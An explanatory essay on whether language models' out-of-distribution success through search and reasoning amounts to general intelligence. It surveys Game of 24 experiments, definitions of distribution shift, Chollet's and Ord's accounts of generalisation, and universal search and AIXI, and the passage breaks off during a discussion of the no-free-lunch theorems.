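# Whether out-of-distribution generalisation through search and reasoning amounts to general intelligence, and how the question is tested

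## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do, including work nobody had prepared it for. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. A familiar complaint about AI systems is that they do well on tasks resembling the examples they learned from and poorly on others. Since 2024 the leading AI companies have built language models that write out long stretches of working before they answer, or that produce many candidate answers and choose among them. These models solve some problems that their makers did not train them on. People disagree about whether this makes them generally intelligent, or at least puts them on the way there. One small puzzle is enough to explain nearly all the technical terms used in this debate.

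### Training, reasoning and checking

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Checking a solution takes seconds, but finding one takes some trial and error. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) multiplies the 24 possible orders of the numbers by the 64 ways of filling the gaps with operators to get 1,536 combinations, not counting the different ways to place brackets.

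A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base this way on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages and e-books. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the examples from which a system learned. A base model's training distribution covers much of the public internet, and the Game of 24 is a popular classroom exercise, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the training data included a puzzle with these four numbers.

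Experimenters who make their own training data know what it contains. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a training set of 500,000 puzzles from Countdown, a general version of the Game of 24 in which the target can be a different number. The targets ranged from 10 to 100, and the experimenters held back a tenth of them for testing. If 57 was one of those, a puzzle with the target 57 is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for a model trained on this set, meaning that it is unlike the training examples in some stated respect. The difference here is narrow, because the target is new but the rules, operations and layout are the same as in training.

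A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, it could write 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6; then 4 × 6 = 24. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use earlier steps in later ones. A chain of thought alone did not help on this puzzle. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a hundred fairly hard games, and it solved 4% of them with a chain of thought and 7.3% with a direct answer. About 60% of the chains failed at the first step. For instance, a chain that starts with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24.

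What changed between that result and the models of 2025 was mostly *reinforcement learning*, which is training by reward instead of by example. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A simple program compares each final answer with the known correct one and pays a reward for a match (a second reward, for keeping to the required layout, can be left aside here). Each attempt then gets a score:

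A = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the mathematics and code in the web text supply the plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning selects, which is relevant to the suspicion that these models only rearrange what they have read.

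A *verifier* is whatever judges a candidate solution, such as the answer key above, a test suite for code, a proof checker, or plain arithmetic in the Game of 24. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes long chains of thought as a result of this kind of training. The first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition during training. As it improved, its responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no worked demonstrations at that stage.

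*Test-time compute is the computation that a system uses to work on a task it has been given, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Longer responses require more of it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes this extra computation as a budget for searching the space of possible solutions.

### Four forms of search

*Search* here means generating and comparing candidate solutions, steps or programs, not looking things up on the web. Yao and colleagues' experiment is old for the field, but it ran three of the four main forms of search on the same model and the same set of puzzles, which makes their differences easy to see.

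| How GPT-4 arrived at its answer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| The most frequent answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| A direct answer, revised up to ten times | 27% |
| 100 direct answers, at least one of them right | 33% |
| 100 chains, at least one of them right | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping the best partial solution at each step | 45% |
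| Tree search, keeping the best five | 74% |

*Sampling many answers* is the simplest form. The model attempts the whole puzzle a hundred times, and a separate step selects one answer. GPT-4 solved 9% of the puzzles when that step was a majority vote. Replacing the vote with a verifier that recognised any correct expression added 40 percentage points, raising the figure to 49%. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports the same pattern in later models, where sampling combined with checking kept improving with more compute well after voting had levelled off.

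*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a 4% chance per attempt would become 98% over a hundred attempts. GPT-4 reached only 49%, so its chances must have been very uneven, decent on some puzzles and close to zero on many others. On those others, a verifier had no correct answer to find.

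*Tree search over steps* compares partial solutions instead of finished ones. Yao and colleagues split the Game of 24 into three equations. GPT-4 proposed several possible first equations, then rated the chance of reaching 24 with the numbers left after each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A program kept the five best and repeated the process. Tree search can therefore discard a bad first equation such as 4 + 9 early, whereas a single chain that starts with it fails. The advantage persisted with the next generation of base models. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scores 9% on the game with a chain of thought and 88% with tree search.

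In a *search over programs*, the candidate is a rule. Suppose a task shows that 2 and 3 give 7 and that 4 and 5 give 21, and the solver must work out what 6 and 7 give. A system can write many short programs, run each on the two worked examples and discard those that fail. "Multiply the two and add one" survives and gives 43, but "subtract one from the first and multiply by seven" also survives and gives 35. The worked examples are therefore an incomplete verifier, because rules that fit all of them can still disagree on a new case. This form of search suits the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs a contest on those puzzles, recounts how the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle, tested them against the examples, and scored 43%.

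*Revising a draft in a loop* means repeatedly trying to repair a single candidate answer. GPT-4 gave a direct answer, and whenever it was wrong, the model received a prompt to reflect on its mistakes and try again, with all its earlier attempts in context. It reached 27% after ten rounds. The loop depended on an outside signal that the answer was wrong, so it too had a verifier.

Commercial systems mix these forms, and their makers seldom publish the details. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from around mid-2025, describes long single chains, methods for recombining pieces of chains, and parallel sampling followed by a vote. It adds that outsiders cannot be sure which company uses which method.

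### Search inside a single chain of thought

In the tree search above, an ordinary program stored the tree and chose where to search next. A reasoning model can do something similar without such a program, because the text it has written can serve as a record of what it has tried.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a small model on this kind of text. They had simple solvers work through Countdown puzzles, wrote out everything the solvers did, including mistakes, and trained the model to continue such transcripts. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10, and from there it reaches only 13 and 7. It returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 and 1. It then returns to the start again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and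 finishes with 5 + 5 = 10. In *Stream of Search*, training on transcripts like this gave 25% better accuracy than training on the shortest correct path alone.

Ordinary text rarely records the search for an answer. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out that textbooks print the finished proof and leave out the approaches that failed. They also examined the reasoning that several models wrote out for one mathematics problem. OpenAI's o1 kept returning to earlier points and repeating itself, much as a written-out tree search does; DeepSeek-R1 checked its own steps many times; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to finish one attempt and start another, which is closer to revising a draft. They do not claim that o1 runs a tree search while it answers, but they guess that its training included examples of search.

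A chain of this sort doesn't guarantee that the model covers every branch, or that the branches it abandons were dead ends. But the search-like behaviour does seem to improve results. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small base models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to check its results and back out of failed attempts, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either, reached 30%. When the researchers first trained Llama on sample solutions that contained backtracking, it caught up, even when every sample solution ended in a wrong answer. Samples padded to the same length with meaningless filler left it at roughly 30 to 35%, so extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

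Trying and checking in this way can still be inefficient. In June 2025, Rahman and Mishra gave 50 rounds of the Game of 24 to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 (*A Fragile Number Sense*, 2025). They barred the models from running code, which would have let them go through every combination. They report that these models, like the earlier ones they had tested, struggled to search efficiently. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced all three.

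A model can also do its working in internal numerical states instead of words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied such a model and decoded which answer it favoured at each step of a multiple-choice test. Nobody had programmed a search procedure into the model, but in 32% of cases it settled provisionally on one option and then moved away from it, usually towards the correct one.

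### Three questions in one

The title question combines three questions that need different evidence: whether a system succeeds outside its training distribution, whether search or reasoning causes that success, and whether such success would amount to general intelligence.

The Game of 24 results are strong evidence that search improved performance. GPT-4 was the same model in every row of the table, and search raised its success rate from 4% to 74%, with some help from the people who decided how to divide the puzzle into steps. The results provide little evidence about novelty, because the games came from a public website and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. The Countdown experiment held back some targets, so its designers knew exactly what was new, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The standard model they used for comparison wrote its solution straight out, with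 no outside search, and still solved 33.1% of the test puzzles. Some success on new cases therefore comes from ordinary learning, and to show that search adds to it, an experimenter has to run the same model with and without search.

Neither experiment tests generality, because even a model that hit every held-back target would have shown only that it can do arithmetic puzzles. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay on whether language models can reason in general, requires both careful step-by-step thinking and the ability to apply it in novel situations. The essay also concedes that people fail at plenty of novel tasks without tools, such as seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, so the standard cannot be success at everything. Defenders of rival definitions disagree about where to set it.

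People give four main answers to the title question:

- Yes: more test-time compute will lead to AGI, a view that ARC Prize saw spreading through the industry in the months after o3's high score on the ARC puzzles in December 2024.
- Search is a necessary part but not the whole, and general intelligence will also take new ideas, for instance about how to join neural networks to search over programs.
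- No, because search only recombines what the system learned in training, so that o1, in the words of ARC Prize, marked a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning".
- No, because lasting learning is missing: the system finishes a task with the same internal settings it started with and carries no new skill to the next one.

The last two answers are both "no", but for different reasons. Someone who holds that search only recombines doubts that the success lies outside the training distribution in any deep sense. A person who objects that lasting learning is missing can accept that the success is out-of-distribution and that search produced it, yet still decline to call the intelligence "general".

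Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the answer. If language models cannot reason about novel problems, and neither larger models nor added tools make up for it, then AGI requires at least one more breakthrough and short timelines become less plausible. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that if no such barrier exists, there is a much stronger case for expecting present trends to lead to systems that do AI research themselves.

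## What counts as out-of-distribution

The statistical definition of "out-of-distribution" is precise and works well when the experimenters made the training data themselves, as with Countdown. It is much harder to apply to a model trained on a large part of the internet. People who argue about reasoning models often use the term without saying which training data they mean or how a task differs from that data.

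### Changed inputs and changed rules

Suppose a training set pairs inputs x with correct answers y, and p(x, y) is the probability of drawing a given pair. The corresponding probability for the test set is q(x, y). A *distribution shift* is any difference between p and q, and *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the two pure cases. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule that links them to answers does not, so p(x) ≠ q(x) while p(y | x) = q(y | x). In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the rule changes, so p(x) = q(x) while p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and tested on cartoons, where the images look different but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

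In a reasoning task such as addition, a test can be outside the training distribution by one description and inside it by another. Suppose a model is trained on sums of two five-digit numbers and tested on sums of two eight-digit numbers. The test is outside the distribution by length, because no training sum had numbers that long. It is inside by rule, because both sets of sums require adding each column and carrying when the total passes nine. A single column has only 200 possible cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), and a large set of five-digit sums contains all of them many times over. The only new requirement is to apply the rule eight times in a row. A claim that the model generalised out of distribution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies "by length".

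In a concept shift, the questions look the same but the rule for answering them changes. For example, if the five-digit sums are marked in base eight instead of base ten, the correct answer to 10,007 + 10,005 becomes 20,014 instead of 20,012. A well-trained model gets such questions wrong because it learned the old rule well. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) shows, for a simplified mathematical model, that error can rise with more training data when the rule has changed, even if it falls steadily when the rule stays the same.

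With a language model, though, the tester would normally write "in base eight" in the question. This puts the new rule in the input and turns a concept shift into a covariate shift, where the question is unusual but its right answer is fixed. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes this conversion as a common way to handle the harder kinds of shift. Most "new tasks" for language models are therefore, formally, new inputs. Usage of the terms also varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, ties concept shift to new categories appearing at test time, and some authors use the term for any distribution shift.

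An input that is rare in training also differs from one that is impossible. Under the five-digit training distribution, an eight-digit sum has probability zero, so p(y | x) is undefined for it because computing it would require dividing by zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in the rule relating inputs to outputs is ill-defined whenever some inputs can occur in training or testing but not both, and offers a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples. In the addition example, the training data don't establish that the plus sign means the same thing for longer numbers, and people supply that assumption themselves. If one training sum in a million had eight digits, the data would provide some evidence about this, and the test inputs would merely be rare.

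Something unusual can still appear many times in a base model's training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so something that occurs once in a billion tokens would occur about 14,800 times in that data.

### Why the definition fails for open-ended tasks

Applying the definition requires knowing p, and no outsider knows it for a commercial model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between inside and outside "blurry" for models trained on web-scale text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) concedes that true out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for such models, so it trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. The experimenters then put typos into a chosen share of the words at test time. They therefore know what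 is new to the model, but the model is a toy and typos are a rather dull kind of novelty.

The opposite approach is to keep the large models and estimate what their training data contained. *OODBench* (2026) does this for models that read images as well as text, using pictures in which the objects or their categories are unusual. It compared the pictures with the training data of openly published models and concluded, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of those models had an overlap of 5% or less. It then uses that result as a premise in its argument about closed models. This is reasonable, but a closed model's training data could overlap more with the pictures.

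A claim about generality covers tasks of every kind, but there is no agreed distribution over all tasks, so full disclosure of the training data would not settle what counts as out-of-distribution. Nobody can say how often writing a sonnet should appear relative to mending a tap or proving a theorem. Whoever assembles a test chooses these proportions, usually without stating them.

Whether a task counts as out-of-distribution also depends on how it is described. An eight-digit sum may be a new string of digits, but solving it takes only familiar column additions. Similarly, a physics problem with new wording may be another application of the conservation of energy. Experts can misjudge what is new, as Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. For each test, they left one group of materials out of training, such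 as those containing a certain element, those containing elements from one row or column of the periodic table, or those with one type of crystal structure. Many of these supposedly out-of-distribution tests turned out to lie inside the training domain. A compound can contain an element absent from the training data and still resemble the training compounds in most other respects, so good predictions on it are weaker evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation than the label suggests.

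### How recent papers use the term

Much of the literature on reasoning models skips these difficulties. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes out-of-distribution performance as performance on "designated" out-of-distribution datasets, which leaves open who designates them and on what grounds.

In practice, "out-of-distribution" often means "from a different benchmark". Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a model to one benchmark without an answer key, rewarding it for answers that its own samples supported, and counted the other benchmarks as out-of-distribution. Three of their five benchmarks are mathematical, and two of those, AMC and AIME, come from successive rounds of the same American competition.

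Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on a thousand hard competition questions known as s1K. They treated new questions from the same sources as in-distribution and five other mathematics sets as out-of-distribution, including MATH500, a selection from the MATH collection. In a separate experiment they trained on MATH and called it in-distribution. The two uses are consistent because the label is relative to the last round of training. But that round is a tiny part of what such a model has learned, so the label is almost no guide to how unfamiliar the questions were to the model. One of their starting models, which had already been trained to imitate worked solutions to s1K, solved 34.6% of the in-distribution questions. It solved 74.6% of MATH500 and 6.7% of AIME 2025, both of which were labelled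 out-of-distribution.

Testing a model on a new subject is a larger shift than testing it on a new exam in the same subject. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and report a 5% gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They call both this benchmark and code out-of-distribution. The gain suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches habits that are useful elsewhere. However, their model was *distilled*, meaning that it had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so science and code were probably not new to it, even though they were new to the reinforcement learning.

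All three experiments are evidence that such training does more than help a model memorise the questions it was trained on, but they are weak evidence about how it would perform on problems unlike anything in the base model's pretraining data.

### Measuring by geometry

A geometric definition might avoid the need for labels. If each training item is written as a list of numbers, it becomes a point in space. The *convex hull* of these points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By the usual definition, a model *interpolates* when a new point falls inside the hull and *extrapolates* when it falls outside. Under this definition, the common complaint that neural networks "only interpolate" can be tested.

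In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) found that new data points with many dimensions usually fall outside the convex hull of the training set. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2) ÷ d points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a tiny colour picture of the sort used in vision research has 3,072 dimensions. They also tested real photographs, using a trained network's 512-dimensional internal representations and a million training images. When they used only 10 of those dimensions, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull, but this dropped to 26% with 20 dimensions and 1% with 30.

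So the best image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time, and extrapolation in this sense is no guide to whether a system will generalise. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images, despite their many dimensions, vary along a curved space with far fewer. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They simulated data on a single curve winding through many dimensions, and the training set still had to grow exponentially for new points to land in the hull. This is because the size needed depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that holds all the data, and a winding curve can span a large one.

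Each side is right by its own measure. A new point between two old ones on the curve is an interpolation when measured along the curve, even though it lies outside the hull. Whether it counts as interpolation or extrapolation again depends on how the data are described. The hull is a poor choice for this debate because it puts a new photograph of a cat and a proof of an open conjecture in the same class.

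In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) divides points outside the convex hull into two kinds. Those within the *affine hull*, which is the line, plane or larger flat space in which the data lie, extended without limit, call for extrapolation, and those outside it call for *hyperpolation*. If all the data lie along a straight line drawn across a sheet of paper, extrapolation deals with points further along the line, and hyperpolation deals with points elsewhere on the sheet.

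It sounds impossible to infer anything about the rest of the sheet, but sometimes one can. Ord imagines scientists who measure a height at every point along a line and find that it follows

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 is an arbitrary-looking constant. It is also 20², so the scientists might try putting y² in its place:

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

This is the pattern of circular ripples around a stone dropped in a pond, and the original curve is a slice through it, 20 units from the centre. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same slice. The ripple pattern is the best guess because it is simpler than the slice and has no unexplained constant. Ord thinks there may be a best answer, other than copying the curve sideways, only when the whole is simpler than the part.

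His three-way division is cleaner than the two-way one, but how it classifies a test still depends on how the data are described. If we write each sum in the addition example as a pair of ordinary numbers, the training pairs spread out over a plane and an eight-digit pair lies further out on the same plane, so the test is extrapolation. If we instead write each sum in sixteen slots, eight for the digits of each number, with leading zeros for shorter numbers, six of the slots always hold zero in training. An eight-digit sum uses all sixteen, so it lies off the flat space of the training data, and the same test is hyperpolation.

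When Ord applies the idea to creativity, it becomes a suggestive metaphor, because nobody has coordinates for ideas. In 2024 he judged that generative models were bad at leaving the space of their training data, and cited the apparent lack of any new result in mathematics or science from such a model. There is now a reported counterexample. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the third benchmark from ARC Prize, an organisation sceptical of inflated claims, cites a system published by Steve Hsu in late 2025 that found a new result in quantum physics. Ord's definitions cannot settle whether that result lies outside the space of earlier physics or only further along within it.

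Another of Ord's examples bears more directly on search and reasoning. Some models turn a still photograph into a few seconds of film. Each later frame lies outside the space of the still, so this is hyperpolation, and the models do it well because they trained on many pairs of stills and films. Ord says they have learned how to generalise, whereas most systems learn one generalisation. A photograph can be new to such a model even though the kind of task is completely familiar. Similarly, a problem may be new to a reasoning model, but reinforcement learning on thousands of assorted problems may have made dealing with new problems routine.

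The other example is evolution. Eyes and wings lie far outside the range of life three billion years ago, and no process predicted them from the organisms of that time. Mutation produced variants and the environment tested them, which makes evolution a search with a verifier. It reached new forms in small steps, without any ability to hyperpolate.

### Novel to the builders as well

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He notes that "earlier" is ambiguous. *System-centric* generalisation requires the situation to be new to the system, while *developer-aware* generalisation requires it to be new to the people who built the system as well.

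The distinction matters because a system's builders can work out how to solve the problems in advance. In the 1960s, a program named ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, knew the form of the puzzles and how to solve them, so in Chollet's view the intelligence was Evans's. A company does something similar when it studies a published test and generates thousands of practice tasks in the same style. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its first two puzzle sets.

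Chollet grades generalisation by how much is new:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing uncertain | Noughts and crosses by going through every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a known task | Sorting new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a field of related tasks | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones | Humans, and perhaps other intelligent species |

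He uses "generality" only for extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation.

Applying the developer-aware standard to a language model takes more than asking its developers what they know. That could work for ANALOGY, which had one author. A language model's useful knowledge comes from millions of people who wrote web pages, and the company's staff may never have heard of a problem whose solution is on an old forum in the training data.

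Chollet also gives a formula. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and S the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when it has T to work from. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) ÷ H(S)

The result runs from 0, when the training solution already handles the test, to 1, when it doesn't help. He illustrates the idea with three labelled points on a line. The system is trained on −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the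 "false" one. This program is longer than the rule because handling unexpected cases takes extra code, which the shortest solution to past cases leaves out.

In the addition example, the shortest program that gets every five-digit sum right is presumably ordinary addition, because storing all 8.1 billion answers or adding a rule to stop after the fifth column would make the program longer. Ordinary addition also solves eight-digit sums, so the formula gives a generalisation difficulty of about zero, which makes the eight-digit test in-distribution. But a neural network may not learn the shortest program, and one that has learned to add only five columns will fail the test despite its near-zero difficulty. The formula measures the gap between two sets of problems, not what a particular network learned from the first set.

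The developer-aware version adds the initial state of the system, I:

developer-aware generalisation difficulty = H(S | T, I) ÷ H(S)

This is very nearly the quantity that people are arguing about, which is how much of the solution the system still had to find, given everything it started with. For a reasoning model facing a puzzle, I contains the whole trained network. If the network already contains the solution in some form, the difficulty is low, however odd the puzzle looks to a person. Nobody can calculate this difficulty, because no general procedure computes H even for short programs, and here I consists of billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly unknown.

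*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) tries to make "out-of-distribution" computable. It has systems write their solutions as flow diagrams, then scores the distance between a new task's diagram and the training diagrams from 0 to 1. The score applies only to tasks that fit this format, and it doesn't account for the system's prior knowledge.

### A practical test of novelty

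*ARC-AGI-3* is a benchmark of small interactive games, or "environments", each meant to differ from existing video games and from the other environments. As a practical check during development, it treated two environments as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs placed end to end.

This test is related to Chollet's formula but uses real programs instead of ideal ones, and it is lenient. Suppose each environment takes a 100-line program and the two programs share 90 lines. A joint program needs 110 lines instead of 200, a saving of 45%, so the environments pass as distinct. If the separate programs are the shortest possible, the saving can never exceed 50%. A program that solves both environments also solves the harder one, so it is at least as long as the longer of the two separate programs, and that program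 is at least half their total length. Real programs are longer than necessary, so the test catches somewhat more, but it still mainly weeds out near-duplicates.

It also compares environments only with one another. Two games can be wholly unlike each other and still both be close to something in a model's training data. The designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but they could not make a program-length comparison with a model's training data because they did not have it.

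Their other precaution was to make the private environments, on which they score models, different from the public ones, with little overlap in how the games work. This is simpler and seems to me sounder in principle, because they can check and defend the claim that the private set is out-of-distribution relative to the public set.

### Whether people generalise out of distribution

Researchers rarely apply these measures to people. One common answer to sceptics about AI is that people would do badly on them too. A person facing an unfamiliar problem mostly applies a concept that someone else taught them, which makes the problem another case of a known kind. Small children need weeks to work out which block goes through which hole in a toy, while adults see it instantly because they already have the concept. People saw objects fall for thousands of years before anyone wrote down Newton's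 laws. On this account, most people rarely invent concepts, and when they do, the process is slow and clumsy and relies largely on concepts they already have.

Chollet holds nearly the opposite view. He says humans show extreme generalisation in both senses, adapting quickly to novel situations from little experience and coping with circumstances that no earlier human met during evolution. *ARC-AGI-3* goes further and claims that language models' reasoning is bound by knowledge of a field, while human reasoning is not.

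Much of this disagreement comes from using different reference sets. Driving a car is a striking case of generalisation relative to what evolution prepared people to do. It is less striking relative to a learner's own experience, which includes an instructor, a highway code and years as a passenger. Chollet's claim is strongest on the first comparison and the sceptical claim on the second.

There is some direct evidence that people can go beyond their data. Ord cites a 2012 psychology experiment by Lucas and colleagues, in which people generalised into a dimension where they had no examples, in a way that fitted a preference for mathematically simple rules. The experiment shows that people can do this, but not how often they do. The *ARC-AGI-3* environments provide similar evidence. Ten members of the public tried each one without instructions, and the designers considered only those that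 at least two people solved completely. But the designers also restricted the games to concepts they take to be innate, such as solid objects, simple geometry and things that pursue goals, so only the rules were new to the players.

If the human standard is what people ordinarily do, it consists mostly of applying familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. A machine does not fail that standard just because it only recombines what it learned, since most human problem-solving does the same. A critic needs a further objection, such as that the machine needed vastly more examples to acquire its concepts, or that its recombinations fail sooner. If the standard is inventing concepts on the scale of Newton's, nearly every person fails it, so it cannot be the threshold for human-level generality. It would also compare a single system with the combined efforts of many people over centuries, and Chollet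 notes that pooling individuals over time makes humanity more general than any one person.

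## What search can add, in theory and in board games

Theorists have precisely described systems that try every possible program. Such a system would need no training data, so nothing could lie outside its training distribution. With unlimited computation, search alone would be enough for generality. The practical question is how a search can succeed after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

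### Trying every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure, now called *universal search*, for solving any problem whose answers a program can check. It runs every possible program side by side and tests whatever each one produces. A program l bits long gets a 2^−l share of the running time, so each extra bit halves the share. If some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, universal search solves it in roughly 2^l × t steps, where t includes the time spent on checks.

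The multiplier 2^l depends on the length of the successful program, not on the size of the problem, so in theory no other method is faster by more than a constant factor. But that constant can be impractically large even for a short program. If a program of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, could solve the problem in a microsecond, universal search could need 2^100 microseconds, or about 40,000 trillion years.

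Many tasks have no answer to check, only better and worse results over time. Marcus Hutter's *AIXI* is a theoretical agent for such tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and drops those that conflict with what it has observed. It then considers all possible future interactions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the weights, and even with them the calculation would be far too long to carry out.

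Legg and Hutter use the same ingredients to define intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is anything computable that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which the definition caps at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe therefore counts about a millionth as much.

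This supplies the distribution over all open-ended tasks that the definition of "out-of-distribution" lacked. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Doubling each number's position in the sequence gives 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, where k is the position, also fits all four numbers but gives 58. Testers mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

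By this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score. They suspect that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms.

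The measure has several problems. The length of the shortest program depends somewhat on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Simple environments also dominate the sum, so proving hard theorems would add little to a system's score. And because nobody can compute K, the formula defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. An earlier test in the same spirit, the C-Test, replaces K with a quantity of Levin's that counts running time as well as program length. Its questions resemble ordinary IQ items, such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j, but each has a calculated complexity. People have taken the test with sensible results, though it only covers sequence completion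 and doesn't require them to act.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for this particular formula. The objection affects a central part of the definition, because the razor determines the weights, and different weights could produce a different ranking of agents.

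### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics, including Edmonds, have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which concern averages over all possible problems when every problem has equal weight. For example, three closed boxes may each contain a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. If someone opens the first box and finds a coin, four arrangements remain, two with a coin in the second box and two without. They have learned nothing about the other boxes, so no rule for choosing which to open next can beat any other.

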